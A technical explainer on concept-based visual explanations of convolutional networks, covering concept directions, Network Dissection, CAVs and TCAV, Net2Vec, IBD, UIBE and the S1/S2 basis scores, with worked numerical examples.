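# Concept-based visual explanations of convolutional networks: supervised and unsupervised extraction of concept bases

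## Concept directions in a convolutional layer

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those it receives. People can read the network's answer, such as "living room" or "airport", but not the reasons for it, because the numbers in between are not labelled with what they represent. In concept-based visual explanation, researchers look for patterns in a layer's output that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sky, wheel or red. They use these patterns to identify what the network detected, where in the image it was, and how much each concept contributed to the chosen class.

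A convolutional layer represents each region of an image as a vector, or list of numbers. Most of these methods rely on the fact that regions showing the same concept tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. A concept basis is a set of directions, each meant to represent one concept. Researchers can learn one from images in which people have marked the concepts, or search for one without such annotations.

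### The output of a layer

A convolutional layer has filters, which are small arrays of learned weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input, and at each position the layer computes one number from the values under the filter. The numbers from one filter form a grid called a channel (or unit). A layer with D filters outputs D channels, each with H rows and W columns, for a total of H × W × D numbers.

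The feature vector of a position in the H by W grid consists of the values of all D channels there, and D is the feature dimension of the layer. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) also call this vector a "patch embedding" in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, since it describes a patch of the image. The grid usually shrinks with depth while the number of channels grows. In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, the block for a 224 by 224 pixel image measures 14 by 14 by 1,024 at one stage and 7 by 7 by 2,048 at the end. The last convolutional layer thus turns one image into 49 feature vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

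The region of the image that can affect a given feature vector is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of layers:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Here k_l is the width of the filters in layer l, and s_l is the stride, the number of places a filter moves at each step. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first of the three has stride 2, the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels.

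In deep networks the receptive field is very large. Araujo and his co-authors compute a width of 212 pixels for VGG-16 (an older 16-layer network) and 483 for ResNet-50. Both networks have a total stride of 32, so the fields of neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart. In VGG-16, neighbouring fields therefore share 180 pixels of their width. In ResNet-50 the field is more than twice as wide as the image, so every feature vector in the last layer depends, in principle, on every pixel.

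The usual justification for treating a feature vector as a description of the patch at the centre of its receptive field is that pixels near the centre reach the vector by many more paths through the network than pixels near the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels falls off roughly as a bell curve around the centre, and that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. Treating the vector this way is therefore reasonable, but it is an approximation. Two identical patches of blue may have different vectors because there is a boat some distance from one of them.

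### Projection, threshold and mask

To read a concept off a feature vector x, one projects it onto the concept's direction w, a vector of the same length D. The projection is the sum of products w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_Dx_D. When w has length 1, this number is the distance that x extends along w, and a larger number stands for more of the concept. Adding a threshold b turns the direction into a concept detector, which reports the concept as present wherever

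w·x − b > 0.

The vector w is perpendicular to a flat boundary whose position is set by b, and the detector fires for every vector on the side w points toward. Many methods replace this hard cut with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the boundary, so that the detector can be adjusted in small steps during learning.

Applying the same w and b at every position of the grid gives a grid of zeros and ones, called the detector's mask. For example, suppose the grid is 2 by 2, D = 2, and the direction for sky is w = (0.8, 0.6) with threshold b = 4.5.

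| Position | Feature vector x | w·x | w·x − b | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| top right | (3, 4) | 4.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| bottom left | (5, 0) | 4.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| bottom right | (0, 5) | 3.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The detector finds sky in the upper half of the image because, in this toy layer, sky corresponds to both channels being fairly high. Neither channel could identify it alone. The first channel is highest at the bottom left, so any threshold low enough to include both top positions also includes that one. The same is true of the second channel at the bottom right.

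A mask with 7 by 7 positions is much coarser than the image. To overlay it, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) enlarges the grid of projections to the image's resolution by interpolating between neighbouring values before applying the threshold. This smooths the outline but adds no detail. At 7 by 7, each position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the mask for a lamp post narrower than that will be too wide however good the direction is.

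### The natural basis, and bases of other sizes

Every layer already has one basis, called the natural basis, with one direction for each of its D channels. The vector e_1 = (1, 0, …, 0) points along the first channel, e_2 = (0, 1, 0, …, 0) along the second, and so on up to e_D. Projecting onto e_i returns the value of channel i, so interpreting what a single unit detects is the same as interpreting one direction of the natural basis.

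The number of directions in an extracted set, the basis size I, need not equal D. In linear algebra, a basis of a D-dimensional space has exactly D members, none of which is a combination of the others, so every vector can be written in terms of them in exactly one way. The literature on concepts uses the word more loosely. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (IBD), a supervised method, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) learn directions for 660 concepts and speak of an "interpretable basis", although the last layer of two of their networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, has only 512 channels. In those networks, at least 148 of the 660 directions must be combinations of the rest. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (UIBE), Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) state that such a basis need not be orthogonal (its directions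 need not be at right angles) and may have more or fewer than D members.

The loose usage does little harm when one only reads concepts from a vector, since each projection w·x is well defined whatever other directions are in the set. It matters more when one writes a vector as a sum of concept parts. If I is greater than D, the same vector can have many such sums, and if I is smaller than D, some of the vector is generally left over. UIBE treats the D − I missing directions as a residual without an interpretation.

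### Comparing a mask with a labelled image

One can check whether a detector has found sky by comparing its mask with the region that a person has labelled as sky in the same image. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that lie in both the mask and the labelled region, divided by the number in at least one of them.

Suppose the image in the toy layer example has 4 by 4 pixels, so that each grid position covers a block of four and the mask covers the 8 pixels of the upper half. Suppose the labelled sky also has 8 pixels, 6 in the upper half and 2 in the lower. The intersection is 6, the union is 8 + 8 − 6 = 10, and the IoU is 0.6. Accuracy would be 12 correct pixels out of 16, or 0.75. Accuracy is misleading because most concepts are rare, so a detector that never fires is right about nearly every pixel even though its IoU is zero.

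The score for a whole dataset is the sum of the intersections over all images divided by the sum of the unions. If the sky detector also fires on 4 pixels of a second image that has no sky, the score becomes 6 / 14, or about 0.43. Zhou, Bau and their co-authors restrict both sums to images that have labels of the relevant kind, because an image without texture labels, for example, may well contain textures.

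IoU values in this field tend to be low, and readers used to accuracy percentages can easily misjudge them. In the same work, a channel counts as a detector for a concept once its IoU exceeds 0.04. The values are low partly because each channel's threshold is set so that it fires at only the top 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when every pixel in the mask is correct.

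The labels usually come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled in *Network Dissection* from ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, reports that Broden has 63,305 images and 1,197 classes. There are 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, presumably because some classes belong to more than one category. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Software assigned the colour labels.

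One pixel can carry several labels. A black pixel on the left front leg of a cat is "cat", "leg" and "black", so three different detectors could all correctly fire there. Broden merges synonyms, ignores distinctions such as left and right, and keeps only labels with at least 10 samples. Coverage is still very uneven, with an average of 59,250 sample images per colour, 491 per object and 38 per scene.

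Broden is still widely used, as *CE-FAM* (2025) notes, but its vocabulary limits what anyone can measure with it. A direction that responds cleanly to something Broden has no label for will score poorly, and the score alone doesn't distinguish it from a direction that responds to nothing in particular. Broden+, a revised version with 1,002 classes, merges near-duplicates and drops the colours.

### Why directions might carry meaning

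Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas use the standard term "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that deep networks encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of their feature vectors. This is an assumption, since nothing in the design of a CNN requires a concept to correspond to a direction.

Early evidence for concept directions came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. They compared the images that most activated a single unit in a high layer with those that most activated a random direction, that is, a random mixture of units. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common with one another as those for a single unit, and the researchers concluded that single units are in no way special. However, they only inspected a few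 top-ranking images per direction by eye. This is a lenient test, since a direction may look consistent at its extreme and still mix several concepts at more ordinary values.

Zhou, Bau and their co-authors got a different result with a stricter test. They rotated the feature space at random, scored the resulting directions against Broden, and found fewer matches with concepts than for the original channels, although the rotated vectors contain exactly the same information. I take the two results to mean that some directions are much more meaningful than others and that finding them requires a search. The rotation test compares the channels only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen set could do better than the channels.

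Linear probes provided the other early support. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze a trained network and fitted a separate linear classifier, the probe, to the output of each layer. A probe can only take weighted sums of the features, so its error measures how well flat boundaries can separate the classes at that depth. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they averaged each channel over the grid and gave the probe the resulting D numbers. The error fell at almost every step, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last.

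Deeper layers also have more channels, which by itself makes linear classification easier. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so channel count cannot fully explain the drop. Depth also changes the form of the information about the image, though it adds none, because each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output. The last layer of a classifier computes class scores as weighted sums, so training favours features that weighted sums can separate. Features should be easiest to separate this way near the top of the network, and both IBD and UIBE work mainly on the last convolutional layer.

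The probes predicted the classes on which the network had been trained, so they are only indirect evidence about concepts such as wheels or sky. Alain and Bengio also found that, on the handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights already reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe shows that a direction separates the examples, but not that training put the concept there or that the network uses it.

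### What "supervised" refers to

A supervised method finds concept directions using concept labels. IBD, for example, trains one detector per concept on Broden's outlines. An unsupervised method uses only the feature vectors, and the directions it finds are unnamed at first.

Whether a concept basis is supervised is separate from whether the network was trained with labels. The networks to which IBD and UIBE were applied had all learned from images with class labels, so an "unsupervised basis" is normally a basis for a supervised network. The reverse is also possible, as Zhou, Bau and their co-authors used Broden to examine networks trained without class labels, for instance by restoring colour to grey photographs. An unsupervised method can also use labels after it has learned the basis. UIBE learns its directions from Broden's images without the annotations, then uses the annotations to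 name and score the directions.

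## Learning directions from labelled images

To find a direction for a concept such as sky, researchers train a linear classifier on labelled images to separate the feature vectors of sky from other feature vectors, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. Supervised methods differ mainly in how researchers prepare the training examples, which affects the resulting direction a good deal.

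### From labels to a direction

Supervised methods start with a list of concepts and a probe dataset, which is a set of images in which people have marked those concepts. The network under study stays fixed and supplies the feature vectors.

Masks drawn on the image must be shrunk to the size of the grid. IBD (Zhou et al.) uses nearest-neighbour sampling, which gives each position the label of a single pixel near its centre. With a mask of 224 by 224 pixels and a grid of 7 by 7, the sampled pixels are 32 pixels apart, so an upright lamp post 10 pixels wide falls between them about two times in three. The lamp post is then missing from the shrunken mask, and the positions that cover it in the image become negative examples.

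Vectors that show the concept have the label y = 1 (positives) and the others have y = 0 (negatives). A logistic classifier assigns each vector x a probability p = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid and b is the detector's threshold with its sign reversed. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

in small steps, each of which changes the weights by

Δw = η Σ (y − p) x,

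where η is the step size. Each positive adds a share of its own vector to w and each negative subtracts a share. The share is large when the classifier is wrong about the example and close to zero when it is confidently right. The final w, the normal vector of the boundary, is the concept's direction.

The direction w therefore describes how the positives differ from the negatives. This is easy to see with the difference of means, an even simpler classifier that subtracts the average negative from the average positive. In a layer with two channels, if the positives average (4, 3) and the negatives average (1, 3), the direction is (3, 0), which uses only the first channel. If the same positives are compared with negatives that average (4, 0), the direction is (0, 3), which uses only the second channel and is at right angles to the first direction.

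### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), which can be learned without outlining the concept in each image. An analyst collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a negative set of random photographs. Each label applies to a whole image, so the classifier's input is the layer's whole output, flattened into one vector of H × W × D numbers (100,352 for the last layer of ResNet-50).

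A CAV of this kind therefore has separate weights for stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) split such vectors by grid position and measured the length of each piece. When the concept could appear anywhere in the probe images, the lengths were even across the grid when averaged over many training runs. When they trained a vector for red on synthetic images with red shapes on only one side, the pieces for the other side had lengths near zero. The vector labelled "red" therefore represented red only on the side where the shapes had appeared.

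The sets of images can be small. Kim and colleagues examined the class "dumbbell" using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. They found that arms mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried, which agrees with earlier visualisations that showed dumbbells with an arm attached. But a classifier with 100,000 weights can separate almost any 60 images into any two groups, so fitting the training images doesn't show that it has learned the concept. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of images produces a CAV.

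Researchers check a concept vector by measuring the concept classifier's accuracy on held-out images and by retraining the vector many times, typically 500, with a new random negative set each time. For every vector they compute a TCAV score, the share of a class's images whose class score rises when the layer's output moves slightly along the vector. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test removed vectors for "dotted" that had made dots look important for recognising zebras.

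The negatives can also be images of other concepts. To get a "relative CAV" for stripes, Kim and colleagues train on striped images against dotted and meshed ones. Features that all three textures share tend to cancel, so the vector represents what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes. This helps with fine comparisons, but the vector no longer detects stripes in general.

### Learned filter weights in Net2Vec

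In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used labelled images to test whether single channels are enough to represent concepts. They worked mostly with AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, and used 1,189 concepts from the Broden dataset, 682 of them with pixel-level masks.

Their segmentation method first turns each channel k into zeros and ones, using the same top-0.5% threshold T_k as *Network Dissection*. It then learns one weight per channel and predicts the mask

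M = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k > T_k]),

where A_k is the value of channel k at a position and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A position belongs to the predicted mask if M is above one half. The weights apply to the zeros and ones, so w is not quite a direction in the space of feature vectors: doubling a value that already exceeds its threshold changes nothing.

Fong and Vedaldi describe their loss as binary cross-entropy weighted by the concept's size, although their printed formula omits the logarithms. With the logarithms restored, the loss for one pixel is

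−[α · y log M + (1 − α)(1 − y) log(1 − M)],

where y is the pixel's label and α is one minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If a concept covers 5% of the image, α is 0.95 and a missed concept pixel costs 19 times as much as an equally wrong background pixel, which keeps an empty mask from having a low loss.

For comparison, Fong and Vedaldi chose the single channel with the highest IoU on the training images. To see how many channels a concept needs, they kept only the F channels with the largest absolute weights and trained new weights for those. They varied F from 1 to 224 in the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. Average IoU peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For parts and materials, it then fell as F grew, which they attribute to less stable training with more weights to fit.

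A second version of the method predicts whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. It takes each channel's average over the grid as input and samples equal numbers of images with and without the concept. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single channel.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
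| Segmentation (IoU) | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Classification (accuracy) | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

Even for colours, combinations of channels did up to four times as well as single channels. Fong and Vedaldi report typical improvements of two to four times for networks trained with class labels and five to six times for networks trained without them.

The falling percentages for segmentation in deeper layers seem to come more from overfitting and a coarse grid than from single channels that represent a concept especially well. The concepts for which combinations lost mostly had only 10 to 100 training images, or covered less than 1% of the image on average. Choosing one channel out of 256 needs far fewer examples than fitting 256 weights.

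Fong and Vedaldi train and score the segmentation weights only on images that contain the concept. A wheel detector is therefore trained to separate wheels from car doors and road, but not from a round clock in an image without wheels. False alarms on such images don't lower its IoU either, so their IoU values are not comparable with scores that sum over the whole dataset.

### One classifier per concept in IBD

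For IBD, Zhou and colleagues wanted directions for explaining scene and object classes, so they used the objects and parts from Broden but not the colours, materials or textures. They also dropped every concept with fewer than 10 images, which left 660 concepts in about 30,000 images. Each training example is the feature vector of one grid position. Since several concepts can be present at the same position, they trained a separate logistic classifier for each concept.

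Most positions show no sofa, so Zhou and colleagues resample the data to a fixed ratio of 20 negatives per positive. They also use five rounds of hard negative mining, which finds negatives that are hard for the current classifier and trains on them. For sofa, these are more likely to be armchairs and beds than patches of sky. Such examples contribute most to w under the update rule above, which moves the direction toward whatever separates sofas from similar furniture.

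The length of a learned weight vector depends on training conditions, such as the number of examples. Zhou and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting a mean from the vector and dividing the result by its length. The resulting direction is therefore close but not identical to the classifier's normal vector.

Mean average precision measures how well the classifiers rank positions with the concept above positions without it. For networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG-16, 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50. Objects and parts are therefore easier to detect with a flat boundary in the ResNets than in the other two networks. These scores are averages over 660 concepts, so they don't show how well the classifier for any particular concept performs.

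### What the labels fix in advance

A supervised basis can only contain concepts that someone has labelled. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by which labels were available. They explained the same scene classifier with two parts of Broden, fitting the classifier's predictions to the concepts labelled in the images. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

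The labels also fix the number of directions at one per concept. If office chairs and deckchairs occupy different parts of the feature space, a single direction for "chair" has to approximate both. Two labels always produce two directions, even if the network barely distinguishes the concepts.

For a new network, researchers can reuse the same labelled images and outlines and only have to retrain the classifiers. The method's code page, CSAILVision's *IBD*, offers Broden as a download of about 1 GB, along with a finished basis for one ResNet-18 and a script for training a new basis.

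A new domain needs new labels, often from specialists. Nicolson and colleagues studied melanoma, a skin cancer, using a dataset in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. They still had to label three more by hand, which were dark corners, dark borders and rulers. For these they labelled whole images, which takes less work than drawing outlines.

### Correlated concepts

A classifier can use any feature that distinguishes the positive images from the negative ones, including features that merely accompany the concept. When Kim and colleagues trained a CAV for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the training photographs wore suits and ties.

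Nicolson and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, to study how associations between concepts in the training data affect TCAV scores. In one version of the dataset, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red, although they could also have other colours. They trained a network on each version and tested the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not involve colour. In the first network, only the vectors for stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores across several layers, while in the second the vector for red also had high scores.

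The second network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it almost certainly did not use red to recognise the class. The vector for red contained part of the direction for triangle. In a third version, where red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept. No classifier could separate the two concepts better with those images, because their labels were the same.

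The vectors for concepts that exclude each other can have negative similarity. Nicolson and colleagues often found this with different colours, so the vector for red also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

The type of label affects which correlations a direction captures. In Net2Vec, the closest concepts to dog were cat and horse when the weights were learned from outlines, but muzzle and paw when they were learned from whole-image labels. A dog and its muzzle usually appear in the same photographs, so whole-image labels hardly distinguish them.

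A classifier can be accurate even if its direction does not isolate the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that classifiers deliberately built to exploit spurious correlations were nearly as accurate as standard ones. It therefore proposes other measures, including how well a direction segments the concept and how robust it is to changes in the images. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adjusts the directions after they are learned, making them more nearly orthogonal. Some overlap is legitimate, however, because concepts such as "sky" and "blue" often occur together, and a network may well represent them in related directions.

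### The choice of negatives

The melanoma study shows that there may be no good set of negatives. With random skin images as negatives, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where 50% is chance. Nicolson and colleagues then used images that the experts had labelled as lacking the concept altogether, and accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%.

But the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now, oddly, most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures". Their cosine similarity was 0.11, while the similarity between "regular vascular structures" and every other concept was zero or negative. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative examples caused this. With the difference of means, for example, subtracting the same negative average from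 two groups gives both vectors a common part, which here would represent having visible vascular structures at all. The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support meaningful TCAV scores.

### Stability across runs and datasets

Random negatives also make a CAV vary from one run to the next. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove, under mild assumptions, that the summed variance of the vector's entries over repeated runs falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many random examples. Their experiments with images, tables, text and vision-language models, using 10 to 300 random examples, agree with this. The difference of means gave the steadiest vectors for a given amount of computation.

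Extra random images are easy to obtain, so this problem is largely solved for the vector. The TCAV score is harder to stabilize. It counts only whether the class score rises or falls, and for some images the effect is so close to zero that tiny changes in the vector reverse it. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant as the number of random images, N, grew. They recommend averaging the scores of several vectors, each trained on a modest number of random images.

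Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute that advice. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so an effect near zero counts as about one half. Under a Gaussian model, they show that one vector trained on all the images can then match the average of many, with no larger variance. This suggests that unstable scores come more from the hard cut-off than from the vectors.

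Both remedies address chance variation in the sampling. Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem holds the concept images fixed, so a vector's limit still depends on those images and on the source of the random ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts separately on ADE20K and on Pascal, using the same network. The classifiers separated the concepts reasonably well in both datasets, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions also have similarities near zero. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock".

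Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from differences in what the datasets contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Low similarity somewhat overstates the disagreement, because two classifiers can have different weights along directions in which the feature vectors hardly vary and still give nearly the same output. Even so, describing such a vector as "the network's direction for rock" relies heavily on one dataset.

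### Information the network does not use

The caveat about linear probes also applies to concept classifiers. Schnoor and colleagues therefore use classification accuracy to test whether a concept is present, and the sensitivity of the class score to test whether the network uses it.

A concept can be detected accurately in a layer without having a clear effect on the network's classifications. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer they tested. But moving a layer's output along the vector for stripes indicated a positive influence on the classes tiger and leopard only near the end of the network. They found no clear effect in earlier layers.

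Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a related objection. If a network recognises bathrooms from toilets and showers, then toilets and showers should presumably be at least as easy to recognise as bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the features of a ResNet-18 and compared the classifiers' precision with a scene network's precision on its own classes, adjusting for how common each concept or class was. The concepts were much harder to learn than the classes. In one explanation of "bathroom", every concept, including toilet, shower and bathtub, was harder to learn than the class itself.

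The comparison favours the classes, because all the scene network's layers were trained to recognise them, while the concept classifiers used features from a network trained on ImageNet. A network could also recognise a class reliably by combining several unreliable cues. The result is still a reason for caution about concepts with weak classifiers, because a direction that often fails to identify toilets correctly is weak evidence that toilets were the reason for the network's answer.

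## Naming directions and scoring a basis

An unsupervised method returns directions without names. One direction may respond to sky in every image, but the method outputs it only as a list of D numbers. To name the directions and judge how good the whole basis is, researchers usually use labelled images to check which concept each direction matches best.

### Network Dissection

The usual procedure comes from *Network Dissection*, in which Bau and colleagues named the individual channels of image classifiers. They marked the 0.5% of positions where each channel was most active, enlarged the resulting mask, and compared it with each of Broden's 1,197 concepts. They gave the channel the label with the highest IoU and counted it as a detector if that IoU exceeded 0.04. The procedure involves no training, and it works for any direction because projecting feature vectors onto a direction gives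 a grid of numbers, just as a channel does.

For a layer with 256 channels, this takes 306,432 IoU values. A channel's IoU may exceed 0.04 for several concepts, but only the concept with the highest IoU becomes its label. Bau and colleagues then score the layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts among the labels, so ten channels labeled "sky" count once.

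The 0.04 cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters how many channels count as detectors but leaves the networks' ranking stable. The count is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for stating what share of a network's channels has a meaning.

They had paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the labels. The raters saw 15 images per channel, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases were Network Dissection labels, and others came from people who had looked at the same kind of images. Zhou and colleagues add in the journal version that the raters did not know the source of each phrase. The table gives the results for AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs.

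| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels with a human description that raters accepted | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human phrases rated as descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels rated as descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the channels in the top row, so they leave out about a quarter of layer 5 and larger shares of the earlier layers. Even in layer 5, raters rejected 29% of the automatic labels. The labels do worst in layer 1, where 55 of the 57 channels respond to colours or textures. Bau and colleagues say that Broden has only enough colours and textures to match a minority of the channels there.

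### The random-rotation experiment

To compare channels with random directions, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the feature space of the same AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each rotated channel was a mixture of all 256 original ones. Using Network Dissection, they found 80% fewer unique detectors among the rotated channels than among the original ones.

Rotating the values does not change the class scores if the network then undoes the rotation. Interpretability in this sense is therefore separate from how well a network classifies.

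Mixing lowers the scores because a mixed channel responds to more than one concept. Suppose a rotated channel is the sum of one channel that responds to dogs and another that responds to sky. Its highest values come partly from dogs and partly from sky, so its mask overlaps only partly with either label.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the space in stages, using fractional powers of Q to go from no rotation to the full rotation. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of the fully rotated space.

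However, the 80% figure depends on the cut-off. A channel whose IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.03 leaves the count just like one that drops to zero, so the average loss of overlap may have been smaller. The experiment also covers only one layer of one network. It is good evidence that the natural basis is more interpretable than a typical random basis, but the size of the difference may not carry over to other networks.

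### Separate splits and learned thresholds

For UIBE, which searches for directions whose detectors rarely fire together, Doumanoglou and colleagues kept most of this procedure and made two changes.

They divide Broden into a training split and a validation split. They choose each detector's label on the training split, then compute its IoU for that label on the validation split. Each label is the best of up to 1,197 candidates, some of them rare, so a detector can match one partly by luck. Scoring on new images removes that advantage. Directions from a supervised method already have names, so they need only the validation split.

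UIBE also learns a threshold for each direction, which Doumanoglou and colleagues use instead of the 0.5% rule. A detector for a common concept such as walls can then fire on most of the wall, so the 0.5% rule no longer limits its IoU to a low value.

But they compared UIBE with the natural basis using the 0.5% rule for the latter, so some of the difference between the two may come from the thresholds rather than the directions. Tuning the channels' thresholds on the training split would separate the two effects.

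### Two scores for a whole basis

Doumanoglou and colleagues summarise a basis with two scores that need no cut-off. Let φ_i be the validation IoU of detector i for its assigned label. For any threshold ξ between 0 and 1, one can count the detectors with an IoU of at least ξ. The score S1 is the area under this count:

S1 = ∫₀¹ Σ_i 1[φ_i ≥ ξ] dξ.

For S2, let N(ξ) be the number of different labels that have at least one detector with an IoU of at least ξ. Then

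S2 = ∫₀¹ N(ξ) dξ.

S2 is the count of unique detectors from Network Dissection, taken over all cut-offs instead of at 0.04.

Both integrals reduce to simple sums. In S1, the order of the sum and the integral can change without affecting the result. The term for detector i equals 1 as ξ runs from 0 to φ_i and 0 after that, so its area is φ_i. In S2, a label counts until ξ passes the IoU of its best detector, so the label contributes that best IoU. This gives

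S1 = Σ_i φ_i = I × (mean IoU),

S2 = Σ_c (highest φ_i among the detectors with label c).

Suppose a basis has three detectors. Two are labeled "sky", with IoUs of 0.30 and 0.20, and one is labeled "car", with an IoU of 0.10.

| Threshold ξ | Detectors that reach ξ | Different labels that reach ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| above 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

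Each of the first three rows spans 0.10, so S1 = 0.10 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.60 and S2 = 0.10 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.40. The sums give the same values, with S1 = 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60 and S2 = 0.30 (sky) + 0.10 (car) = 0.40.

Published numbers agree with the reduction. Doumanoglou and colleagues report an S1 of 50.29 for one basis of 512 directions in their work on Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP), the successor of UIBE. Dividing by 512 gives 0.098, which matches the mean IoU of 0.1 they list, after rounding.

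### What raises S1 and S2

IoU is never negative, so adding a direction can't lower S1. A basis of 2,048 directions with an IoU of 0.03 each has an S1 of 61.4, higher than the 51.2 of a basis of 512 directions with an IoU of 0.10 each, even though none of the 2,048 directions counts as a detector by Network Dissection's standard. An earlier score by Losch, Fritz and Schiele divided by the number of directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues omitted this division to compare bases of different sizes in absolute terms, but comparing their S1 scores partly measures their size.

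S1 also grows with duplicates. Ten copies of a sky detector with an IoU of 0.30 have an S1 of 3.0 and an S2 of 0.30. For 1,280 directions that principal component analysis found in EfficientNet, an image classifier, S1 was 48.01 and S2 only 3.12.

Detectors that share a label can also find different parts of a concept. For example, one detector may fire exactly on the blue half of all sky pixels and another exactly on the cloudy half. Each has an IoU of 0.5, so S1 is 1.0, the same as for a single perfect sky detector. S2 is only 0.5, although the two detectors together find all of the sky. S2 therefore undervalues a basis that divides a concept into meaningful parts. S1 avoids this problem but overvalues a basis with duplicate detectors. Reporting both scores helps, but they still do not show whether detectors with the same label find different parts of a concept or duplicate each other.

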